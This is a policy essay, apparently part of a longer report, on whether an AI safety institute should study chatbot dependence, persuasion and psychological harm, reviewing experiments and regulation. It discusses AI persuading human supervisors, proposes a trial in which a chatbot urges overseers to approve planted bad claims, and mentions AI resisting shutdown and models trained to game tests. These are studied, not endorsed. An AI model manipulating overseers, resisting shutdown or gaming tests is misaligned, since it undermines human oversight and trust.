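The main evidence against the test-bed argument comes from the British institute's largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from tiny open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, typically about nine minutes long, with a model that was trying to change their view.

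On average, the conversations shifted people's views by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the best model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

To find out what made the models persuasive, the researchers told them to use different strategies. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that involve more attention to the listener did worse than the plain instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens sympathetically. The other was moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to values the listener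 already holds.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving the model information about the participant's views or background increased persuasiveness by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so two extra claims were associated with a larger gain than the average from personalisation. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions, and 75% among models that had been through a company's own training.

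Using a larger model helped, but training helped more. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Picking the most persuasive of a dozen replies made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older of those two versions.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell simply because a model that produces claims as fast as it can gets more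 of them wrong.

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about mass persuasion by studying dependence. People become attached to a chatbot that is warm, always available and familiar with their lives, but they change their minds about housing policy when a chatbot gives them a lot of apparent facts. A cold, tedious chatbot with plenty of statistics might therefore be more persuasive than a warm one, even though users would not become attached to it.

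A later contest between chatbots and skilled humans suggests the same thing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. But they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

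The limit cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7. An institute could use this result directly. If a model's advantage depends on how many claims it makes, an organisation could require its AI agents to make their case to human supervisors in a few short sentences. However, this idea comes from research on political argument, not research on attachment.

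### Opinions and actions

The evidence about facts mostly concerns opinions, whereas loss of control would more likely depend on actions. For example, a supervisor who gives a model the password does the damage even if they privately doubt the model. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the British institute's researchers and others compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. They found virtually no correlation (0.05) between how much each combination changed people's support for a petition and how many more people it got to sign.

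Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking for gradually larger commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

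This leaves more room for everyday research than the opinion studies do. People are often drawn into relationships through small commitments that gradually grow, so a study of AI companions might help explain how a system could lead an employee from a minor favour to a major breach. But every strategy worked fairly well, and no participant had a previous relationship with the chatbot. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour is getting people to engage with the chatbot at all.

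If they are right, dependence might matter because it gives a chatbot more time with a person, even if it makes no single argument more convincing. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day gives it far more chances to persuade them than someone who uses an assistant to check train times.

### Months of use and a single conversation

Attachment takes weeks to develop, but most persuasion experiments consist of one short exchange with a stranger. In *Tailored to you*, a longer Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, others had a questionnaire profile of the user, and others had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it, depended more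 on repeated use than on personalisation, which a single session could not have shown. But people who feel closer to a chatbot won't necessarily let it change their politics.

The most direct evidence on long-term influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, recruited American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

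Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the result by roughly one percentage point and the open conversation by roughly 21.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a persuasive message was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had the most openings also received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest,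 yet their opinions moved no further. A passing remark during a chat about household bills evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

The secret campaign also had a drawback for the persuader, since users were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. An institute could do this without knowing anything about users' emotional lives.

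The experiment weakens the idea that familiarity alone gives a chatbot power over people's opinions. The effect was larger among users who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060, compared with 0.021 among the rest), but the gap could easily be due to chance. The participants also weren't emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They were paid to plan trips and check facts with a new app, and they knew the study might include persuasion. People who use companion chatbots talk to them about personal matters for hours, which gives the chatbots many more chances to persuade them and perhaps more trust to exploit. The trial can't rule out a much larger effect on these users.

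Repetition might also matter because the effects of one conversation fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their contest with human persuaders, mostly about ten months after it. The models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of a campaign that depended on single conversations would largely wear off before the next election, but a companion could repeat its message every evening. The researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

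### Volunteers and real targets

Most participants in the persuasion studies were adults paid to take online surveys. None of the studies described here tested ministers or engineers who oversee AI systems. A minister could be harder to influence because she has advisers, opponents and usually some knowledge of the subject, or easier because she is busy and may rely on a model's summary instead of reading the original. Such an engineer knows more about the system's weaknesses than most people, but may also work with it all day.

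Ordinary voters are closer to the volunteers, but in real life they have to choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, the UK AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, using a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount as searching the internet did. Chatbots that nobody has set up to persuade may therefore do little political harm, and the danger depends more on who controls them, which a survey of lonely users wouldn't reveal.

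### An experiment that would test the link

The test-bed argument is reasonably strong for sycophancy but weak for dependence. Training on approval can produce both flattery and deception, testers can look for its effects in ordinary products, and developers can change the training. The methods for studying dependence transfer better than the findings. An institute that can run a month-long trial with human participants can use that skill to study officials or code reviewers. But there is little evidence so far that whatever makes people attached to a chatbot also makes them change their minds, or that understanding that attachment would alter the institute's precautions against loss of control.

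But the evidence against a link is indirect, because none of these studies first made people attached to a chatbot and then had it try to influence them. The British institute could do this by extending its relationship trial. Volunteers would spend a month with either a warm or a cold version of a model. In a final session, half of each group would talk to the chatbot they had been using, and the other half would talk to one with a different name and no memory of them. Every chatbot in that session would use the same arguments in the same neutral tone, so that only its history with the user varied.

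The session would include two tasks. In one, the chatbot would argue for a little-known policy. In the other, the volunteer would supervise the chatbot by checking a batch of expense claims it had processed, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would plant errors in some claims, and the chatbot would urge the volunteer to approve those claims. The researchers would learn more about human oversight from the number of bad claims people approved than from another measure of opinion.

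If attachment gives a chatbot influence, people who spent the month with the warm version should give in more often than the others, and the difference should be larger with the chatbot they know. If they also give in more to the unfamiliar chatbot, the month has probably made them more trusting of AI in general, which might be a bigger problem.

The trial would need about 3,100 people in total, slightly fewer than the institute's original relationship trials, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between those two differences. That gap is slightly more than half the effect of the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 12,500 people. A smaller follow-up with civil servants or professional code reviewers could test whether a large effect also appears in people with real responsibilities.

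If the larger trial found no difference, the institute would have little reason to study companion apps to help prevent loss of control, though it might still study them for their users' sake. If the trial found a clear difference, the institute could advise AI companies and government departments to have people who don't talk to a model every day check its most important decisions.

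## Which public body is best placed to deal with psychological harm

One argument, based on division of labour, is that an AI safety institute is the wrong body to deal with psychological harm, even if chatbots seriously harm some users. Most remedies require a company to act, for example by redesigning a product, checking users' ages or letting people cancel. Regulators of online safety, consumer protection, health and data can order such changes and fine companies that refuse, while the British institute can only ask. Judging whether a user is ill and whether a chatbot contributed also takes clinical training, which few machine-learning engineers have. On this argument, an institute that took on emotional dependence would do other bodies' work badly and neglect tests that nobody else can run.

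The British government has reasoned similarly. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*. He also invited MPs to tell him about any gaps in the law on chatbots.

### What British regulators can do now

In a hypothetical case, a thirty-year-old man talks to a companion app until three every morning. He has tried and failed to stop, his work is suffering, and he no longer sees his friends. When he says goodnight, the app's character tells him she can't bear to be alone. When he tries to cancel his subscription, she begs him not to, then offers a discount.

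Several regulators could take up part of his case. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court. It might well object to a character that begs a customer to keep paying, but it would have weaker grounds if the app were free. The data protection regulator could ask what the company does with his confessions. The medicines regulator can act on chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), but his app is presented only as a girlfriend and makes no such claim.

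None of these bodies could act simply because a user can't stop using a product. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked the companion app Replika in 2023, partly out of concern for emotionally fragile users, and later fined its maker €5 million. That was quick and forceful by the standards of AI regulation, but the authority was punishing failures in age checks and in the legal basis for using people's data. A company could correct both and leave its users just as dependent.

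Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, is the obvious candidate, but whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works rather than how it affects people. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service the Act covers: those that let users share material with one another, those that search more than one website or database, and those that publish pornography. The Act therefore covers an assistant that searches the web, but not a companion chatbot that talks only to its user, answers from its own model and can't produce pornography.

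Even where the Act applies, it does not require providers to avoid making adults dependent. They must deal with illegal content, such as encouragement to suicide, and with content that is harmful to children. It is not illegal to tell someone you will miss him, and each of the messages that keep the man awake may be harmless on its own.

Ofcom's enforcement reflects these limits. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, a companion service with 100,000 to 300,000 monthly users in Britain, but the issue was age checks for pornography (SCL, *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, 2026). Ofcom says that it can act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change is up to ministers and Parliament. It is unlikely to stretch its powers, since it describes its general approach to AI as a "bias against intervention", combined with a willingness to act promptly where necessary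 (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom is nevertheless gathering evidence on the subject. Its latest survey found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or to have someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. In the same week, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a collection of research on how people in Britain use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety.

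*AI Chatbots* (2026), by the suicide prevention charity Samaritans, calls on the government to extend the Act to every chatbot, including standalone companions, and on Ofcom to publish guidance for their providers. It also asks Ofcom to monitor dependence, unhealthy attachment and the effects of suddenly withdrawing a chatbot from people who rely on it. Samaritans would thus give this work to Ofcom rather than the institute. But the charity attributes part of the problem to long waits for NHS treatment, which neither body can shorten.

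### What ministers have promised

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that her officials had found that the Act did not cover all chatbots. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers a power to close the gap, and on 8 December 2026 the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives an example of the gap. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images created by its chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

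The consultation covers a wide range of AI services, including image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess the risk of their chatbot producing illegal material and reduce it. If they didn't, Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ministers plan to put regulations to Parliament in 2027.

The proposals would matter a great deal if a standalone chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself. They wouldn't help a user who can't log off, because they concern illegal content and dependence isn't illegal. They also wouldn't cover a chatbot that agreed with someone's delusions, unless it also said something illegal.

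The previous government came closer to regulating dependence in July 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that chatbots would have to impose regular breaks on users under 18, partly because of emotional attachment. In its consultation, 59% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. But the department now responsible for online safety did not mention breaks in its December announcement.

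Nobody yet knows how long the breaks should be, how often they should come or whether they would help. A teenager whose chatbot companion is unavailable for ten minutes might talk to her sister, or she might open another chatbot. For social media, the government first asked some 300 teenagers to spend four weeks with a curfew, a daily limit, no apps at all or no change. For chatbots, it promised the breaks first and left the details to experts.

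Ministers also plan to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and to restrict "intimate functionalities" on others. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that nobody has defined the term and that romance isn't the main reason teenagers use AI companions. He surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who had used AI as a companion, most of whom used ChatGPT. Their most common reason was getting advice, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason.

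The strictest British guidance on dependence comes from the education department. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the department tells developers not to make products that imply emotions, cultivate personal relationships or prolong use, and warns against phrases such as "You can trust me". But its standards are for products sold to schools and colleges, so a pupil who uses an impersonal chatbot in class might still spend the evening with one that says nobody else understands her.

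### American laws, inquiries and lawsuits

American states have moved faster. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have rules for minors. Some states concentrated on children because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

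California and New York passed laws on AI companions in 2025. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night might never see the three-hour reminder.

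California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose assistant could fit that description even if its maker never advertised it as a friend. This breadth is wise because JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between companions and ordinary chatbots that people use for company. It attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as sycophancy and tricks that prolong conversations.

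Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that so many state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and protects few children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms. The objection is fair about compliance costs, but industry standards need an agreed way to measure harm as much as laws do.

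In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children, and how they make money from users' engagement. The commission can issue such orders without accusing anybody of breaking the law. This power is a strong reason to leave dependence to regulators, because the best evidence about it is in companies' own records, which the British institute has no power to demand.

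State attorneys general enforce consumer law in the courts. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's review of the complaints, the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. A state can obtain internal documents during such a case and, if it wins, penalties and changes to the product. But a lawsuit usually starts after people have been harmed, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a court rules.

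The attorneys general seem aware of this. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies, and asked for safety tests before release and outside audits. This is close to what the British institute does for cyberattacks.

### The European ban and the Chinese measures

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative practices since February 2025. A company may not sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic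 situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Psychological harm can count as significant harm under the Act, and harm to one person may be enough. In this respect the ban is broader than the EU code of practice, whose harmful manipulation category concerns large populations and powerful people. A lawyer for the thirty-year-old could argue that the character's begging made him renew a subscription that was ruining his life. The case would be much weaker if he had grown fond of a pleasant chatbot that never begged, because the ban covers improper methods of influence, and people can become dependent without them.

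China has the most direct rules. Its 2026 measures on human-like AI services are the only rules Ifländer and colleagues found that explicitly prohibit such services from several activities. The measures call for "emotional boundaries" and for preventing "overdependence" and the replacement of social contact by AI. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to assess how dependent each user was and to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

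Such monitoring raises concerns about surveillance. The provider has to analyse a user's most private conversations to judge whether she depends on its chatbot. The agency in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also polices what people say online. Australia's plans have raised a similar worry. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics have called the proposal "Orwellian".

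The table shows how much each set of rules would help the man in the example if he lived under it.

| Rules | Main enforcer | Help for a dependent adult |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | None, unless the app produces illegal content |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users, who can sue | Little, because the break reminders are for minors |
| New York's companion law | State attorney general | A reminder that he is talking to software, which he knows |
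| EU ban on manipulation | National authorities | Possible, if the begging changed his decisions and did him significant harm |
| China's 2026 measures | Cyberspace Administration | The most on paper, since providers must prevent overdependence |

### What an institute could add

Outside China, then, regulators have strong powers over companies but few rules about dependence itself. Parliament or Congress could write such rules without involving an AI safety institute. But a regulator would need to know which products make people dependent, and Ifländer and colleagues say the field still lacks measures of dependency that work at scale. California requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but has no equivalent requirement for dependence. Chinese officials would probably struggle to disprove a provider's claim that its users are merely enthusiastic.

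An institute can supply some of these measurements, for example on disclosure. California, New York, the EU and China all require companies in some circumstances to tell users they are dealing with AI. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes a Character.AI character that was asked in November 2026 whether it was human and replied, "Yes, I am." Anyone can collect one such answer, and a notice elsewhere on the screen may still satisfy the law. Measuring how a model responds to the thousands of ways people ask the question is much harder, but the British institute's *RealityTest* already does it. A regulator could use that test instead of designing its own.

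The institute's other advantage is early access. Regulators usually first see a chatbot when the public does, and by the time they have investigated it, many people may have grown attached. Ifländer and colleagues note that some users report grief comparable to losing a person when a company changes or closes their companion. An order to fix a chatbot that encourages too much attachment could therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect. If testers found the problem before release, the company could fix it before users grew attached.

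Supporters of a role for the institute add that most people who use AI for emotional support use general-purpose assistants, which the institute already tests. That is a good reason not to limit rules to companion apps, but a legislature can cover general-purpose assistants by writing a broad definition, as California did.

Ofcom could also develop more of this expertise itself. Its technical staff already run experiments in its online safety laboratory, and it has a project on how the way people talk about chatbots affects their trust in them. It also exchanges knowledge with the institute, and worked with it to advise companies after Anthropic announced Mythos. The institute's advantage is therefore narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. It sees models early and has run month-long trials with thousands of people, but neither gives it standing to decide how much dependence the law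 should allow.

### A dependence test shared by three bodies

One sensible arrangement would be for clinicians to define the harm, the institute to develop a test for it, and Ofcom to set a legal duty. The figures below are invented, except those that refer to an earlier trial.

A panel of psychiatrists and psychologists would first decide what counts as harm. They might call a user dependent if, over three months, he had repeatedly failed to cut down and his sleep, work or relationships had clearly suffered. This definition would exclude people who chat every evening without such problems. The panel would also help write the test conversations, because engineers working alone would probably write the obvious cases, where suicide risk is very low or very high. Samaritans cite research in which chatbots judged these cases fairly well but struggled with people in between.

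The institute would then build a test that it could finish within a few days, before a release. Simulated users, using wording from real conversations, would say goodnight, mention that they had cancelled plans with friends, or ask for help using the chatbot less. Another model would measure how often the chatbot urged them to stay.

A low score on such a test is useful only if fewer people become dependent on low-scoring chatbots, so the institute would also need to run a trial. Volunteers would use one of two versions of a chatbot for three months. In the test conversations, one version urges users to stay 40% of the time and the other 10%. Researchers would watch for anyone who got into difficulty during the trial, and at the end clinicians would interview the volunteers without knowing which version each had used. If 3% of people became dependent on the version that urges users to stay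 more often and 2% on the other, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is more than twice as many people as in the institute's relationship trials.

Ofcom would decide what to do with the result. For a chatbot with ten million British users, a difference of one percentage point would mean 100,000 more dependent people, enough to justify some burden on the company. Ofcom could require large providers to run the quick test on every major update, publish the score and keep it below 10%, unless they had better evidence that their users were not being harmed. If the trial found no difference between the versions, Ofcom should drop the requirement, even if the transcripts looked alarming.

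The arrangement's greatest weakness is that companies show the institute their unreleased models voluntarily, and they may stop if a bad score can lead to a fine from Ofcom. The institute could protect its access by publishing the test for Ofcom to use on released products while keeping its own early results confidential. But then it might know that a model was harmful and be unable to stop the company from releasing it to millions of people.

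Companies would also train their models to pass the test. A chatbot could learn to say "go and see your friends" whenever someone mentions a cancelled dinner and still be very hard to stop using. The institute could keep some test conversations secret and change them often, but it would have to repeat the expensive trial every few years to check that the scores were still valid.

Definitions might be slow to arrive. American psychiatrists listed internet gaming disorder in 2013 as a condition needing more study, and more than ten years later it was still not a full diagnosis in their manual. The panel could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on a provisional definition for testing only, which doctors wouldn't have to use for diagnosis.

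Ofcom would probably need a new law before it could impose this duty for adults, since the power ministers took in 2026 is for illegal content. The three bodies would also answer to different parts of government, and each could wait years for another to act, so a minister would have to put somebody in charge and set deadlines.

Small apps are a further problem, because a duty on large providers could drive users towards them. When Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services to attract the teenagers who had lost access. CMS considers such services generally far less safe. A small company could afford to run a published test, but Ofcom would first have to identify the company. Samaritans complain that Ofcom's taskforce on small, risky services has taken little concrete action so far.

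### Leaving the research to universities

Academics could do the research instead. One candidate is the AI Psychological Research Coalition, formed in October 2026. Universities employ psychologists and psychiatrists, some of whom treat patients, and their ethics committees are used to reviewing studies of vulnerable people. Academics can also criticise a company without worrying that it will withhold its next model from government testers, although those who depend on the company for data or funding may worry about losing it.

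A coalition of universities would be well suited to run the long trial and help define dependence. It could study people over several years, whereas an institute may have to change direction whenever ministers do. But academics have no right to see models before release, can't make a company hand over its records, and tend to publish slowly. *RealityTest* and the institute's other studies suggest that a state body can do this kind of work well, but most of it doesn't require one.

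If universities ran the trial and Ofcom enforced the duty, the institute would need to do little more than maintain the quick test and run it on new models before release. It would not have to become the main body responsible for psychological harm. If a model scored badly, Ofcom could still demand the company's records.

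## Whether a wider remit would weaken work on catastrophic risk

Even if an institute only maintained a quick test for dependence, someone would have to run the test, a company would have to put up with it, and a minister might have to defend it. According to the argument from focus, work on catastrophes would suffer because engineers would have less time for it, companies would become less willing to share their models, and politicians would start to see the institute as a nanny or a censor. The evidence for each of these three predictions is different.

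### Staff and money

The British institute has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, so money is probably not its main constraint. If each employee costs £150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the staff costs £15 million a year and the funding would cover that for 24 years. The institute also has to pay for computing power and research, but it could hire five psychologists without cancelling anything. The American centre has much less money to spare. Its budget for 2026 is about $10 million, which 50 employees at $200,000 each would use up.

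Skilled people are harder to find than money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than private companies, and call its technical staff its most critical asset. The institute also depends heavily on a few people. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung, who helped build the institute's research programme, stepped back from her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, when she became vice-chair.

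Psychologists and cyber specialists rarely apply for the same jobs. They compete for posts only if ministers cap the institute's headcount. Even then, if a cyber post has been empty for six months because companies pay more, hiring a psychologist instead might do more good.

Work on psychological harms and work on catastrophic risk compete for engineers. The institute's relationship trial needed people who could alter a model's internal workings and keep a chatbot running for thousands of volunteers. The same people could probably also build tests for autonomous agents.

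A quick dependence test would need much less engineering. DSIT, the department that used to house the institute, reported that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the spring of 2026, or about one a month since it opened. If two engineers spent three days testing each model for dependence, the work would take less than a third of one engineer's working year.

But that average doesn't reflect the busy weeks. In the week of the Mythos announcement, losing two good engineers for three days could have led to a missed security flaw. Managers could delay the dependence test until the security tests were finished, but the company might then release the model before the dependence test was done.

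In autumn 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave the clearest warning about staff. They wrote that the institute must avoid overstretching its technical team and should concentrate on work where it adds something unique, not on funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. They did not mention psychology, and they themselves suggested several new jobs for the institute. It could help private firms that check AI systems, develop its testing software into an industry standard, and research ways to verify what AI agents are doing and who is responsible for them. These jobs would take far more engineering time than a trial of companion apps.

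Their warning is therefore about the amount of new work more than its subject. Taken strictly, it would also rule out paying a university to study dependence, which is one of the cheapest ways to study it.

The institute's recent blog posts suggest that, so far, security work is crowding out psychological research rather than the other way round. A scandal could reverse this. If a teenager's death dominated the news for a month, ministers might order the institute to test every chatbot for its effects on children, and its directors could hardly refuse. An agreed limit, such as ten staff positions for psychological research, would give the directors grounds to object, though ministers could still override it.

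### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

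Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model for British testing. On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

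Earlier in the year the US government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. British access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

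The official's explanation had nothing to do with the institute's choice of subjects. The institute lost access even though it had taken the name "security" and spent most of 2026 on hacking and autonomous agents. If anything, America's concern about securing its own systems suggests that governments will guard a model most closely when it is dangerous, which is also when testers of catastrophic risk most need access to it.

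The episode also supports doing some work that doesn't need early access. A month-long trial of a chatbot already on sale could have continued throughout the 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a similar lesson, though not about psychology. They think the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should prove its value in other ways.

### Whether criticism would make companies less cooperative

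A company could also withdraw its cooperation because it disliked what the institute published about its products. It can usually fix a security flaw, but whatever makes it hard for lonely users to stop using a chatbot may also be what makes the product popular. Eight state attorneys general are suing OpenAI, and their lawyers would want a British government document showing that the company knew of such a problem before release. OpenAI's own lawyers might well advise it not to cooperate with work that could produce one.

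The institute's record is mildly reassuring. It has published unflattering research on how chatbots, including OpenAI's, influence people, and OpenAI has since helped fund its alignment programme. In July 2026, a month after *RealityTest* came out, the institute was testing OpenAI and Anthropic models without their usual misuse filters, which would have been difficult without the companies' help.

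But those studies mostly used models that were already public, and none gave a company a score that a regulator could use against it. They suggest that companies tolerate research on influence, but they don't show whether companies would accept having every new product scored for dependence. Testing for dependence only after release would protect the work on catastrophic risk, but it would rule out fixing problems before release.

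### Emotional harm as a political risk

Critics of a wide remit also worry about how it would look. On the day the British institute changed its name, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a commentary on the reasons. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) suggested that governments increasingly saw AI as a form of national power, and that for some people "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". The institute's new focus was on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

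That is an outsider's interpretation, and Kyle gave MPs no such reason for the new name. But he ruled out work on freedom of speech, and Lutnick complained about censorship, which suggests that both governments thought the earlier name, or the work people associated with it, could attract accusations of controlling speech.

"Security" is a politically safer word because hardly anyone will defend a fraudster or a terrorist. If the institute worked on emotional dependence, it would be criticising a legal product that its users like. Ministers also seem more comfortable with security harms. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory powers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, gave cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of the institute's work. She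 did not mention human influence, although it is one of the institute's six research areas.

The danger is greatest when the institute tests whether chatbots reinforce delusions, because somebody has to decide which beliefs a chatbot shouldn't support. Suppose a user writes that God speaks to him through song lyrics. A psychiatrist would want to know much more before calling this a delusion, and a government body that marked a chatbot down for agreeing could look as if it were regulating religion. The institute could avoid most such disputes by using cases that clinicians of different backgrounds agree on, such as a man who believes he can't die and plans to prove it.

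Dependence is easier to test without taking sides. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to use it less and it pleads with him to stay, the institute can criticise the reply without deciding how much anyone ought to chat, because the user set the standard himself. The institute would be more open to a charge of paternalism if it criticised a companion chatbot for being pleasant to a retired woman who enjoys her evening chat.

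Work on persuasion may be more exposed to political attack than either, and people who care mainly about catastrophes often value it. The British institute has tried to change the political opinions of about 77,000 people, which a hostile newspaper could easily describe as the government experimenting on voters. The institute published the results and ministers continued to fund it, so it could probably survive a study of companion apps too.

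The Center for AI Policy criticised the retreat to security, comparing a focus on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. An AI system could cause a disaster without any attacker if it failed while running a power grid or resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down. The word "security" offers political protection, but if ministers took it literally, that protection could exclude some catastrophic risks as well as everyday harms.

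### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

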